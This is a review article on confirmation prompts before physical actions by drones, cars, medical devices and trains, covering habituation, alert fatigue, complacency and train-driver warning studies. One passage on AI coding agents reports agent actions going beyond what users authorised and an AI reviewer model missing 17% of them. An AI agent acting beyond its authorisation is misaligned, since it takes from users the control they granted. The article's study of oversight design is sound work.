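# Confirmation prompts before high-stakes physical actions by robots and vehicles: when they reduce harm and when users learn to ignore them

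## What a confirmation prompt does and how to tell whether it helps

A confirmation prompt is a request that a person must answer before a machine carries out a physical action. A car may show one before it changes lanes, and a drone before it lands on ground that may be unsafe. Machines that move by themselves will sometimes choose the wrong action, and the prompt is meant to let a person check first and stop them. Railways, hospitals, factories and carmakers have all tried versions of this, some for decades, with mixed results. A person who has approved several hundred correct actions in a row may approve the next one without looking, and the prompt then takes up time without preventing any mistakes.

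### The parts of a prompt

When a DJI Matrice 4 drone has only enough charge left to fly back to its Home Point, usually the place of take-off, the pilot's app shows a warning and a countdown starts, according to the user manual (DJI, 2025). The pilot can tap to confirm or cancel the return flight. If the pilot does neither, the drone flies home when the countdown ends.

Other prompts have the same parts: a trigger, a question, a way to answer, a default action if nobody answers, and usually a time limit. For the drone, the trigger is an estimate of how much charge the trip home will use, the question is whether to return now, and a tap on the screen counts as an answer. If nobody answers, the drone flies home. DJI gives the time limit as 10 seconds in a guide to the same feature in an older app.

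A fault in one part of a prompt can make the whole prompt ineffective. The trigger relies on a battery estimate, which DJI warns is inaccurate when the drone is far above or below its return altitude, because the wind differs there. The pilot may also cancel by reflex, and according to DJI's developer support, the prompt does not reappear after a cancellation. The drone then flies on until it has just enough charge to descend, and lands. The pilot cannot cancel that landing, only steer sideways and change the speed of descent. DJI concedes in its guide that misunderstandings of the return function have led to avoidable crashes.

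### Consent prompts and veto windows

When the drone gets home, it scans the ground before landing. If the ground looks suitable, it lands without asking. If not, it hovers and waits for the pilot to confirm. If the pilot doesn't answer, the drone does not land, so silence now has the opposite effect from before.

With a consent prompt, such as the landing question, the machine acts only if the person says yes. With a veto window, such as the low-battery countdown, it acts unless the person says no within a short time. The distinction goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control undersea vehicles remotely. Its scale of automation has ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the human. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces a simplified version, in which the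 computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves" at level 5 and "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" at level 6.

In Inagaki's account, the human keeps final authority up to level 5 but not from level 6 upwards. He does not reject level 6. His example is a combat aircraft system that gives a "pull-up" warning when the aircraft is heading for the ground and takes over the controls if the pilot fails to respond. He also reports a computer simulation that compared levels 5, 6 and 7 in a nuclear plant emergency caused by a burst steam generator tube. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the task, while level 7, where the computer acts first and informs the operators afterwards, put the least mental load on them. Because the operators were also simulated, the results are evidence about timing and workload in a model but provide little evidence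 of how real people treat the veto.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the scale "mind-limiting" because it puts human control and automation on one line, as if more of one had to mean less of the other. This criticism is fair for prompts, since two consent prompts can both be at level 5 even when one shows the person a clear picture of what is about to happen and the other shows only a line of text and a button.

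How the user has to answer a prompt can make a similar difference. CNN (2023) reported that drivers of cars with hands-free driving ordinarily accept a suggested lane change by using the turn signal, but that drivers of a newly launched BMW accept it by looking at an outside mirror. BMW Group's *200 million kilometres of hands-free driving with the BMW Highway Assistant* (2026) describes the same method in the company's current models. A driver can use a turn signal without looking at anything, but answering with a glance at the mirror includes part of the check a careful driver would make anyway. The glance shows only where the driver's eyes pointed, though, and the driver may still not have noticed a motorcycle there.

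The hard part of using a veto window is justifying action when the user doesn't respond. The best justification comes from the LifeVest, a defibrillator that patients at risk of cardiac arrest wear under their clothes. When it detects a life-threatening heart rhythm, it starts a series of alarms, and the patient can prevent the shock by holding down two buttons. *LifeVest Wearable Defibrillator Emergency Patient Management*, a leaflet for emergency crews, explains that the buttons are a test of consciousness. A patient in cardiac arrest can't press them, so the lack of a response is a reason to deliver the shock. The leaflet stresses that only the patient should press the buttons, because a bystander who pressed them could block a shock that the patient needs.

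This reasoning can fail because conscious people are sometimes silent too. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2015), a review of the LifeVest for use by children, covers 758 patients aged 3 to 21. The device successfully treated nine of them for cardiac arrest. It also gave three wrong shocks. In two of them, the device misread electrical noise as a dangerous rhythm and the patient failed to press the buttons. Among adults, the rate of wrong shocks was about five times higher, at one for every 4,200 days of wear.

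A consent prompt therefore keeps the machine from acting when the person is asleep, absent or busy, but not when the person approves every request. A veto window gives no protection in either case.

### Alarms, reminders and interlocks

Alarms and attention reminders resemble confirmation prompts but do different jobs. An alarm reports a condition and leaves the response to the person. For example, the airliner collision-avoidance system TCAS calls out instructions such as "climb", and pilots should start the manoeuvre within five seconds. As Inagaki points out, TCAS cannot fly the manoeuvre itself, so the pilot has no machine action to approve or refuse. An attention reminder checks whether the person is alert. BMW's Highway Assistant, for instance, uses a camera to analyse the driver's gaze and head movements. A driver can pass this check and still agree to a bad lane change.

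An interlock is a device that physically or electronically prevents an action until a condition is met, such as the switch that keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open. It does not rely on human judgement, so it is not vulnerable to lapses in judgement, but it can only enforce conditions that a sensor or switch can detect.

These categories overlap in practice. The "pull-up" warning in the combat aircraft is an alarm, but it also serves as a veto window because the aircraft acts on its own if the pilot does nothing.

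Four more terms describe how people react to safeguards. Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a signal as it repeats, which can happen even when every signal is justified. Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss alerts unread after receiving many that did not matter. Automation complacency means checking a machine too little because it has usually been right, and it can develop without any alerts. Friction is the time and effort a safeguard takes and the annoyance it causes. People tolerate some friction, but past a certain point they try to turn the safeguard off.

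### Why physical action is the harder case

Software designers face a milder form of the same problem. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, such as filling an online shopping cart or editing a set of images. An agent that asks for confirmation only at the end may have built twenty steps on an early mistake, but asking after every step is so tiresome that one participant said "I'd rather do it myself."

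The model times checks to minimise the user's total time. Each check takes a few seconds. If a check turns up an error, the user must inspect the steps since the last approved one, one by one, until they find the first mistake, then tell the agent what to fix and wait while it redoes the work from there. The longer the agent runs between checks, the more likely an error becomes and the more there is to search and redo. In a test with 48 people, checks at the calculated times cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred them.

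This calculation rests on two assumptions. The first is that a user who checks the work will see whether it is right. In the preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, however, the eight participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of those five, they could tell that the result was wrong but did not find the step that caused it. The second assumption is that the agent can always go back and redo a step, so every mistake can be measured as lost time.

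The plainest difference is that a robot or vehicle may be unable to repeat a failed step, as when a drone sinks in a lake. The loss from one wrong approval may therefore be thousands of times greater than the burden of answering the prompt.

Drivers and pilots also have less time to decide. At 130 km/h, the top speed for hands-free driving with BMW's system, a car travels 36 metres for every second the driver spends deciding, and the gap in the next lane may have closed by then. The extreme case in Inagaki's chapter is an engine failure during take-off, when the pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide whether to abort and begin to brake. Aircraft designers respond by reducing the demands on the pilot's attention. If an engine catches fire late in the take-off run, the fire bell stays silent until the aircraft has climbed to, say, 400 feet.

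Waiting for an answer can also be dangerous. A web page can leave a prompt open overnight, but a robot or vehicle can pause safely only where it is safe to stay still. If a drone hovers over ground where it can't land safely while its pilot decides, it uses the charge it would need to reach a better spot.

### The value of one prompt

Whether a prompt is worth having comes down to a sum. Suppose the machine would otherwise act without asking. The net value of asking is then

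p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·R − c

On average, a prompt prevents p·d·L of harm, where p is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, d (the catch rate) is the share of wrong proposals that the person stops, and L is the loss from a wrong action. Its net benefit is that amount minus (1 − p)·f·R, the average loss from refusing right actions, and minus c, the friction of each prompt. Here f is the share of right actions that the person refuses, and R is the loss from each refusal, such as a missed exit or an interrupted job. Where the wait is dangerous, the net benefit also falls by the harm the wait causes.

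Suppose one unit of harm is the bother of answering one prompt, so c = 1. The machine is wrong once in a thousand times (p = 0.001), a wrong action does 10,000 units of harm, and a needless refusal does 20. An attentive user stops 80% of wrong proposals (d = 0.8) and refuses 2% of right ones (f = 0.02). For that user, each prompt prevents 8 units of harm on average but adds 0.4 through mistaken refusals and 1 through the bother of answering, for a net benefit of about 6.6 units. For a user who approves nearly everything (d = 0.05, f = 0.001), each prompt prevents only 0.5 units of harm and is just as much bother to answer. The net result is about −0.5, so this user would be slightly better off with no prompt.

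With these stakes, the user only has to stop somewhat more than one in ten wrong proposals for the prompt to have a net benefit. But this depends heavily on L, the damage a wrong action does. If L is 1,000 units instead of 10,000, each prompt causes a net loss of 0.6 units even with an attentive user.

In this example, 999 of every 1,000 prompts are needless, meaning that the action was safe and correct anyway. Needless prompts wear down the user's attention, so a designer has good reason to cut them. Suppose the machine can pick out the 5% of its actions that contain 80% of its errors, and prompts the user only about those. A thousand actions contain one error on average, so 0.8 errors now fall among 50 prompts, and p rises from 0.001 to 0.016.

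| | Ask about every action | Ask about the riskiest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive user, per prompt | +6.6 | +126.6 |
| Attentive user, per 1,000 actions | +6,600 | +6,330 |
| User who approves nearly everything, per prompt | −0.5 | +7.0 |
| User who approves nearly everything, per 1,000 actions | −520 | +349 |

For a user who stays fully attentive, asking about everything is still marginally better over a thousand actions, because the selective machine lets a fifth of the errors through without a prompt. But selective asking is better if answering twenty times as many prompts lowers the user's catch rate from 80% to below about 77%. The case for fewer prompts therefore depends on repetition making people less attentive, and on the machine's ability to tell its risky actions from its safe ones. A machine that is confidently wrong will leave its worst mistakes out of the 5% of actions it asks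 about.

The same calculation helps in choosing the default. When nobody answers, a consent prompt stops every action, right or wrong, while a veto window lets every action through. Stopping is the better default if p·L is larger than (1 − p)·R, where p is now the chance of error given that nobody has answered. Suppose silence is unrelated to whether the action is wrong. If the machine asks about every action, p·L is 10 and (1 − p)·R is 20, so it should go ahead. Among the riskiest 5%, the figures are 160 and 20, so it should wait. The LifeVest shocks by default because R is a death and L is usually a painful shock, although a needless shock can in rare cases set off a dangerous rhythm.

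### Why the approval rate is a poor measure

The share of prompts that users approve is the easiest of these quantities to collect, but a rate of 99.9% is weak evidence that users have stopped looking. If the machine is right 999 times in 1,000, a user who judges every proposal correctly will approve 99.9% of them.

A user who stops 80% of wrong proposals and almost never refuses a right one (f = 0.001) approves about 998 prompts in a thousand. The user who catches only 5% of errors approves about 999. Their approval rates differ by less than one in a thousand, even though the first user is a good safeguard and the second is close to useless. The attentive user in the worked example approves noticeably fewer prompts, 979 in a thousand, but nearly all of that difference comes from refusing correct actions by mistake.

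Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which proposals were wrong. Waiting for natural errors is slow, because if one proposal in a thousand is wrong, it takes about 100,000 prompts to collect a hundred errors. The alternative is to plant wrong proposals and count how many the user stops. With a physical machine, this is acceptable only if the machine will not carry out a planted action that the user approves.

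## Laboratory experiments on repeated warnings and reliable machines

Habituation, alert fatigue and automation complacency all let wrong actions through, but for different reasons, so they need different remedies. A brighter screen may help someone who no longer notices the prompt, but it does little for someone who has correctly learned that most alarms are false. Researchers have mostly studied these problems separately, using computer warnings, alarms and flight simulators.

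### Repeated warnings fade from attention

People start to habituate to warnings almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) showed people computer security warnings during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply by the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further exposures.

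In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) measured brain activity in 22 participants as they viewed security warnings and screenshots of ordinary programs, such as Word. Participants saw 20 of each six times in random order, and another 20 screenshots only once. Brain activity fell steadily with repetition, by about as much for the warnings as for the ordinary screenshots. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because new images still produced a stronger response than old ones. Activity rose, however, in a network of brain areas that researchers associate with mind wandering.

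Participants pressed a key for more than 94% of the images throughout the session, so a machine receiving those key presses could not have detected that anything was wrong. But they only had to say whether each image was common or uncommon, which doesn't require much reading, so we can't infer from the experiment whether they would have missed a real danger.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed habituation for longer, putting 15 people in a scanner with an eye tracker at the same time of day on five consecutive days. Twenty warnings appeared unchanged four times a day. Twenty others appeared in four versions: one with a symbol, one with a red background, one that jiggled and one that zoomed in. Participants rated how severe each warning was. Their eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention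 recovered only partly overnight, and on the fifth day the scans showed no significant recovery. Attention to the changing warnings declined more slowly.

A person who looks at a warning less may still recognise it at a glance and respond correctly. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which they could count wrong decisions.

The researchers built an app store and told students that it had nothing to do with the research team. Every weekday for three weeks, the students chose three apps out of ten, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The instructions ruled out four permissions, such as deleting the user's photos or charging purchases to a credit card, and every student had to pass a quiz on them before starting. The researchers planted apps that asked for a forbidden permission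 and counted how often students turned them down.

The 102 students in the analysis saw fewer than five warnings per weekday on average. Over the three weeks, the catch rate fell from 87% to 55% among students who always saw the same design, and from 87% to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning reduced the odds of turning down a risky app by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one. These small effects added up because the average student saw about 70 warnings.

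The decline may also have occurred because students learned that the warnings were empty, since nothing bad happened to those who installed a risky app. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true for both groups, yet the group that saw changing warnings did much better. That is a good answer for the 21-point gap between the groups, but it doesn't explain the 11-point decline in the group that saw changing warnings. Impatience may also have caused some of the decline, since students who refused an app had to find another one to complete the day's task.

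The students in this experiment had an advantage over people who use reliable robots or vehicles. More than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so the students regularly practiced saying no, whereas a machine that is wrong once in a thousand actions gives its user almost no such practice. However, a machine may ask for confirmation much less often than the app store did, and breaks seem to help. After a day or more away, the odds that a student would turn down a risky app were about 2.2 times as high, although this estimate is imprecise.

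### False alarms make ignoring reasonable

A person can also pay full attention to an alarm and choose not to act on it. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, interrupted 138 undergraduates with alarms during a demanding task that required quick coordination. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% or so answered either all the alarms or none.

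Probability matching is understandable but usually a poor strategy. Suppose that students in the condition where 75% of alarms were true can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and that missing a true alarm is exactly as bad as answering a false one. A student who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while a student who answers 75% of them at random is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Where 25% of alarms are true, a student who matches leaves three out of four real problems unanswered.

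The strategy also takes no account of the stakes. If missing a true alarm does a hundred times as much harm as responding needlessly, people should answer alarms even when only 2% of them are true. People are right to take false alarms into account, but how much they should discount an alarm depends on how much harm missing it could do.

People ignore fewer alarms when they can check them. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants in all. When no more than half of the alarms were true and participants couldn't check them, most participants left a significant number unanswered. Access to information about whether an alarm was valid dramatically reduced that number, even when checking took more effort, though the workload from other tasks affected the result. This supports putting evidence into a confirmation prompt,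 such as a camera image that lets a driver see the car in the next lane.

It also matters whether the person can understand why an alarm went off. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, compared two kinds of mistaken collision warning in a driving simulator. False alarms went off at random, with no threat the driver could identify. Unnecessary alarms went off in situations that the algorithm classified as hazardous but the driver did not. The false alarms reduced drivers' trust and made them less likely to respond to later warnings, while the unnecessary alarms, which had a visible cause, tended to increase both trust and response. If this holds for confirmation prompts, a robot that asks about a glass near the edge of a table may keep its user's attention even when the glass was never going to fall.

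### Why a good detector still gives mostly false alarms

Better sensors may not solve the problem, as Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) explain in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that even if a detector is sensitive and has a low rate of false alarms, most of its warnings will be false.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how strong this effect is. Let b be the share of situations that are dangerous, h the share of dangerous situations in which the alarm sounds, and q the share of safe situations in which it sounds. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the danger is real is

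h·b / (h·b + q·(1 − b))

Suppose one situation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector sounds in 99% of dangerous situations and 1% of safe ones. In a million situations, the 100 dangerous ones produce 99 true alarms and the 999,900 safe ones produce 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is true, although the detector is right 99% of the time.

| How often the alarm sounds in safe situations | True alarms per million situations | False alarms per million situations | Share of alarms that are true |
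|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 9.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 100 | 49.8% |

Catching the one dangerous situation in a hundred that the detector still misses would barely change these figures. They depend almost entirely on the false alarm rate, which has to fall to a hundredth of its current level before half of the alarms are true. Making the detector less sensitive reduces false alarms, but it also makes the detector miss more real dangers.

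Even a machine that asks for confirmation only before its riskiest actions may ask too often for users to take its prompts seriously. In the earlier example of selective asking, only 1.6% of the prompts concerned an error, so a user who matched probabilities as the students did would check about one prompt in sixty. This is only a guess at how a real user would behave, because 1.6% is far below the lowest reliability that Bliss and colleagues tested.

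### Reliable machines get less checking

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants had to notice these themselves.

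For some participants, the routine detected the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught about a third of its failures, while people with the changeable routine caught about four in five.

When the participants only had to monitor the system, they noticed failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. A steady machine and other work together seem to draw attention away. A company that tests its confirmation prompts on people sitting in a quiet room with nothing else to do will therefore probably find a good catch rate, but the same people may do much worse while cooking or driving.

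Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later evidence in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't remove it. They also examined automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no alert. They concluded that this bias affects teams as well as individuals and that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent it. Telling users to stay alert is therefore a weak safeguard, and adding a second person to approve each action may help less than one would expect.

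*Attention and Complacency* (Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, 2000) argues that missed failures aren't enough to show complacency, because a person with several jobs should check a reliable system only occasionally and will miss some failures even when checking at the ideal rate. To show complacency, the paper argues, an experimenter has to establish that people checked less often than they should have. This seems right as a point about blame, but it changes little for the designer. The failure gets through either way, and if the user was dividing attention sensibly, an appeal to be more careful is even less likely to work.

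### Pilots who had to give consent

Most of these experiments involved alarms or monitoring, not machines that wait for permission. Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter came closer in *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001). Management by consent is aviation's term for automation that asks for permission before acting.

Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while receiving instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict. Either the instruction contained incompatible goals, or the automation was about to carry out a sound instruction inappropriately. The pilots could have refused, but they often failed to notice the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially when they were short of time. They did particularly badly when the problem lay in how the automation would carry out the instruction, and worst when it would do more than they expected.

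The pilots were professionals who knew their aircraft, and eight descents are too few for repetition to have worn them out. Olson and Sarter attributed much of the difficulty to displays that didn't show what the automation would do and to gaps in pilots' understanding of the system. So a prompt can fail the first time someone sees it, for example when a pilot agrees to "descend" without realising that the aircraft will also change speed.

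### Redesigned prompts

The changing warnings in the app store are the best-tested remedy for habituation. They add no step for the user and take little extra time, although in the scanner experiment some animations kept people from fixing their eyes on the warning until the movement stopped. The benefit was still present when the experiment ended after 15 weekdays, but the catch rate was declining in both groups by then. A longer trial might have shown that the changing warnings only postponed habituation.

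Vance and colleagues cite an older experiment by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007), in which people ignored a security warning less often in risky situations when its option buttons appeared in random positions. Moving the buttons would be a bad idea in a car, where the driver needs to find the controls without looking. Changing a warning's appearance has a similar drawback, because a driver with two seconds to respond benefits from recognising the warning instantly.

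Another approach is to change the dialog box so that it directs users to the information they need for a decision. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested such changes, which they call attractors, in *Your Attention Please*. Some attractors are purely visual, while others briefly block the risky option to give users a chance to look at the key information. In one experiment, participants answered the same dialog many times in quick succession before its content changed. According to Vance and colleagues' summary, only 14% immediately recognised the change.

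Everyone in that experiment had seen the dialog so often that the results couldn't show how much of the failure was due to repetition. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014), in *Harder to Ignore?*, repeated the experiment with four levels of exposure. More frequent exposure cut the share of people who immediately noticed the change to about a third. The attractors that remained most effective forced people to interact with the text, for example by typing it out or moving the pointer across it.

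Typing and swiping take time on every prompt, including the needless ones. If such a step takes five seconds, a thousand prompts take about 83 minutes, and a car travelling at 130 km/h covers 180 metres during each one. The delay is easier to justify when a robot is about to use a blowtorch than when a car wants to change lanes. The experiments were also short and online, so they don't show whether people would learn to type the words as automatically as they once clicked the button. Typing the words also wouldn't have helped Olson and Sarter's pilots much if the words didn't mention the change of speed.

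The remaining option is to interrupt people less. Google's Chrome browser asks users whether a website may send them notifications, and most users block or ignore the request. *"Shhh...be quiet!" Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome* describes a test of a quieter prompt that appears only when Chrome predicts that the user doesn't want to be interrupted. The data came from more than 40 million users and 100 million prompts. Users took up to 30% fewer unnecessary actions on the prompts, while the share of requests they granted changed by less than 5%. This remedy saves users time, but Chrome can base its predictions on the choices of millions of other people, and if it guesses wrong, someone misses a notification. A robot's maker will rarely have as much data on a particular kind of action, and a wrong guess could break something.

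### What users of software agents do

AI programming agents provide a large natural experiment in how people respond to repeated requests for approval. Anthropic's Claude Code can edit files and run commands on a user's computer, and by default it asks for permission before many of these actions. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of these prompts.

This approval rate, like any other, reveals little about the catch rate, which could be 100% if users refused exactly the wrong actions, or close to zero if they mostly refused harmless ones. Anthropic nevertheless took the high approval rate as a sign of approval fatigue and built a system in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. That system failed to stop 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, but there is no comparable figure for users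 reviewing actions themselves.

Experience changes how people supervise an AI agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users automatically approved all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work in response to a message) compared with about 5% for new users, which suggests that they had not simply stopped caring.

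Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. That is plausible, and it resembles a move from consent prompts to a veto window that stays open for the whole job. However, people who reach 750 sessions are not a random sample of those who start. They may have been more confident programmers from the beginning, or may give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. People also interrupt to add information or because they have changed their minds, so an interruption doesn't always mean that the user caught a mistake.

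The most useful finding for physical machines is that many people turn the prompts off when the product lets them. If a household robot has an "always allow" setting, heavy users will probably find it and turn it on. It is much harder to predict from software how often they would then step in. Programmers can undo most of an agent's mistakes, and Anthropic classified only 0.8% of the agent actions it examined as irreversible. Someone supervising a robot has to be in the room, watching it, and quick enough to stop the arm before it does harm.

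## Train drivers who must acknowledge a warning

British train drivers answer the same warning throughout their careers, whereas the students in the app-store experiment answered warnings for three weeks. The drivers' warning comes from the Automatic Warning System (AWS), a safety device whose basic function dates from the early twentieth century. Engineers installed the present magnetic version from the late 1950s into the 1970s. The railway writer Adrian Vaughan said of a 1936 forerunner that "No-one ever thought that the driver would ignore the warning."

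### How the Automatic Warning System works

A British colour-light signal shows green when the line is clear, yellow or double yellow when the driver must prepare to stop further on, and red for stop. AWS gives its warning as the train approaches the signal:

1. The train passes over a magnet between the rails.
2. If the signal is green, a bell or chime sounds in the cab and the driver need do nothing. If it shows anything else, a horn sounds.
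3. The driver has a few seconds to press and release a button.
4. If the driver does not respond, the brakes come on.
5. If the driver does respond, the brakes stay off and a round indicator on the desk, the "sunflower", changes as a reminder that the last warning was a horn. Slowing the train is now entirely the driver's job.

AWS is therefore a veto window in which the train will brake unless the driver cancels. This default is sensible for the same reason as the LifeVest's, since a driver who has collapsed won't press the button. But a conscious driver has to cancel the braking almost every time. Even a careful driver who plans to brake gently and in good time for a yellow signal must cancel the warning to keep AWS from stopping the train. The same press can mean "I have seen the signal and will slow down", "there is no need to slow down" or nothing at all, and in each case it removes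 the automatic protection.

The horn is just as ambiguous. McLeod, Walker and Mills (2005), in *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, studied what happened as the railway gave the horn more meanings. Besides yellow, double yellow and red signals, it can warn of a permanent, temporary or emergency speed restriction, or certain level crossings. The sound is always the same, so drivers have to work out its meaning from what they see and what they know of the route. A faulty signal magnet also sets off the horn, because AWS is designed to sound it when the equipment fails.

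### How often drivers cancel without thinking

McLeod and colleagues surveyed 277 drivers, and 155 of them (56%) said they had "automatically" cancelled an AWS warning at least once. Most of those 155 said they had done it one to six times. About 2% said it happened every day. Drivers' reasons included the large number of warnings, long runs of caution signals and personal factors. About a fifth of the reasons concerned warnings for something other than a signal, such as a temporary speed restriction that seemed less important than the signals ahead.

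These figures are hard to turn into a rate. A driver who remembers six lapses in thousands of cancelled warnings has a very good record, if the memory is right. But people are bad at recalling what they do without attention, and a driver who cancels a warning by reflex and then sees the signal anyway may have nothing to remember. The survey therefore probably undercounts automatic cancellations.

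Data from train recorders doesn't depend on drivers' memories. McLeod and colleagues had a small sample of this data, containing eleven horn warnings. In seven cases the driver was already operating the button before the horn began, apparently having seen the magnet on the track ahead. In the other four, the driver took 0.60 seconds on average to press it, and never more than 0.89. Immediately after cancelling the warning, the driver began to brake in three of the eleven cases and was accelerating in five.

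According to the paper, accelerating after a warning is mostly legitimate. For example, when trains bunch up behind an emergency speed restriction, a driver may cancel several horns in a row without needing to brake because the train is already moving slowly. A quick press can also be legitimate, because a driver who read the signal ten seconds earlier has nothing left to decide when the horn sounds. That driver will press as fast as one who never looked, so response time can't distinguish attentive drivers from inattentive ones, for much the same reason that an approval rate can't. Eleven warnings from one driver, on one route and one day, are also far too few to describe drivers in general.

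A 2004 study for Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board found that more experienced drivers took considerably longer to respond to AWS, according to *Literature review on cognitive impacts of cab warning systems and train control* by Rad, Lefsrud and colleagues. These drivers may have been slower because they had learned to check the signal before touching the button.

The horn also helps in a way that the survey and recorders don't show. Witnesses told the inquiry into the 1997 Southall rail crash that drivers always look at a signal before AWS sounds. *Analysing and modelling train driver performance*, by McLeod, Walker and colleagues, reports that a study of drivers' eye movements contradicted this. At a significant proportion of signals, the driver was looking elsewhere until the sound drew their attention to the signal. AWS seems to work reasonably well as an alarm, but its weakness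 is that it treats the button press as evidence that the driver has understood.

### Mistaking what the horn refers to

McLeod and colleagues were concerned about drivers misreading the situation, which they call a mode error, more than about drivers pressing the button too fast. In a mode error, the driver hears the horn and cancels it correctly, but mistakes what it refers to and doesn't brake. In the industry's incident data for 1996 to 2002, the most common cause of a signal passed at danger (a train passing a red signal without permission) was a driver's failure to respond to an earlier caution signal.

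One of the paper's twenty scenarios shows how this can happen to an attentive driver. A train is accelerating out of a slower section and has reached 60 mph. The line speed ahead drops from 90 mph, so a magnet triggers the horn to warn of the restriction, but trains on this stretch never reach 90 and drivers learn to cancel the horn and carry on. Today the signal just before the restriction is yellow, which is unusual. The driver cancels two horns in quick succession, and the sunflower stays on. It could refer to the signal, which requires braking, or to the restriction, which as usual requires nothing. If the driver assumes it refers to the restriction, the train will approach the next signal, which is red, too fast to stop.

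The researchers marked which of eighteen risk factors were present at each moment of the twenty scenarios. Four came up most often: expectations about the route, uncertainty over what a warning meant, a sunflower that could refer to more than one thing, and warnings that needed no action. The researchers concluded that the additional uses of AWS should be assumed to have made drivers less reliable. This is a structured judgement, because the method assumes that more factors mean more risk, and nobody compared accident rates between lines with many of the extra magnets and lines with few.

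Drivers, however, said the network would be less safe if AWS warned only of signals, even though they ranked the three kinds of speed restriction as the uses most likely to increase risk. Both views could be right, because a horn before a sharp speed restriction may well prevent accidents there while making every other horn slightly less informative. This loss of information is spread over the whole network, so people can easily overlook it when deciding whether to install another magnet.

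Even a driver who interprets the horn correctly has to remember it. Rad and colleagues report that 77.1% of drivers in one focus group said they had at least occasionally forgotten what the signal showed after acknowledging AWS. They also cite 1983 research on fighter controllers indicating that people may become unsure what an active alert refers to after about seven seconds. A train at 100 mph covers more than 300 metres in that time. The sunflower is meant to help drivers remember, but it shows only that the last warning was a horn, and they have usually forgotten something more specific.

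The simplest remedy is to remove horns that never require action, for instance by setting the line speed in the scenario above to one that trains can reach. Rad and colleagues recommend different tones for "approach" and "stop", and a different button for acknowledging each. An experimental version called Pro-Active AWS required the driver to answer with the colour of the signal ahead. Unlike pressing a single button, answering correctly every time requires knowing what the signal shows. This resembles the dialog boxes that made people type out the key words, and has a similar drawback.

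### Acknowledged warnings before collisions

The Italian investigators Pasquini, Rizzo and Save (2004), in *A methodology for the analysis of SPAD*, combined incident databases with fieldwork among drivers. They found that working practice sometimes differed considerably from what the warning system's designers had assumed. In one incident they analysed, a driver missed a stop signal despite an audible warning that the driver had to acknowledge with a button. The warnings were typically uninformative and inaccurate, according to a summary in Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues (2024), *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs*. Many experienced drivers kept a finger on the button to silence the sound at once, and many pressed it without looking at the screen that explained the warning.

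Keeping a finger on the button is a reasonable response to a warning sound that is rarely useful. It also means the driver has decided to acknowledge the warning before it sounds. The fieldwork can't show how often this led to harm, but the habit was common enough for investigators to see it among ordinary drivers on ordinary journeys.

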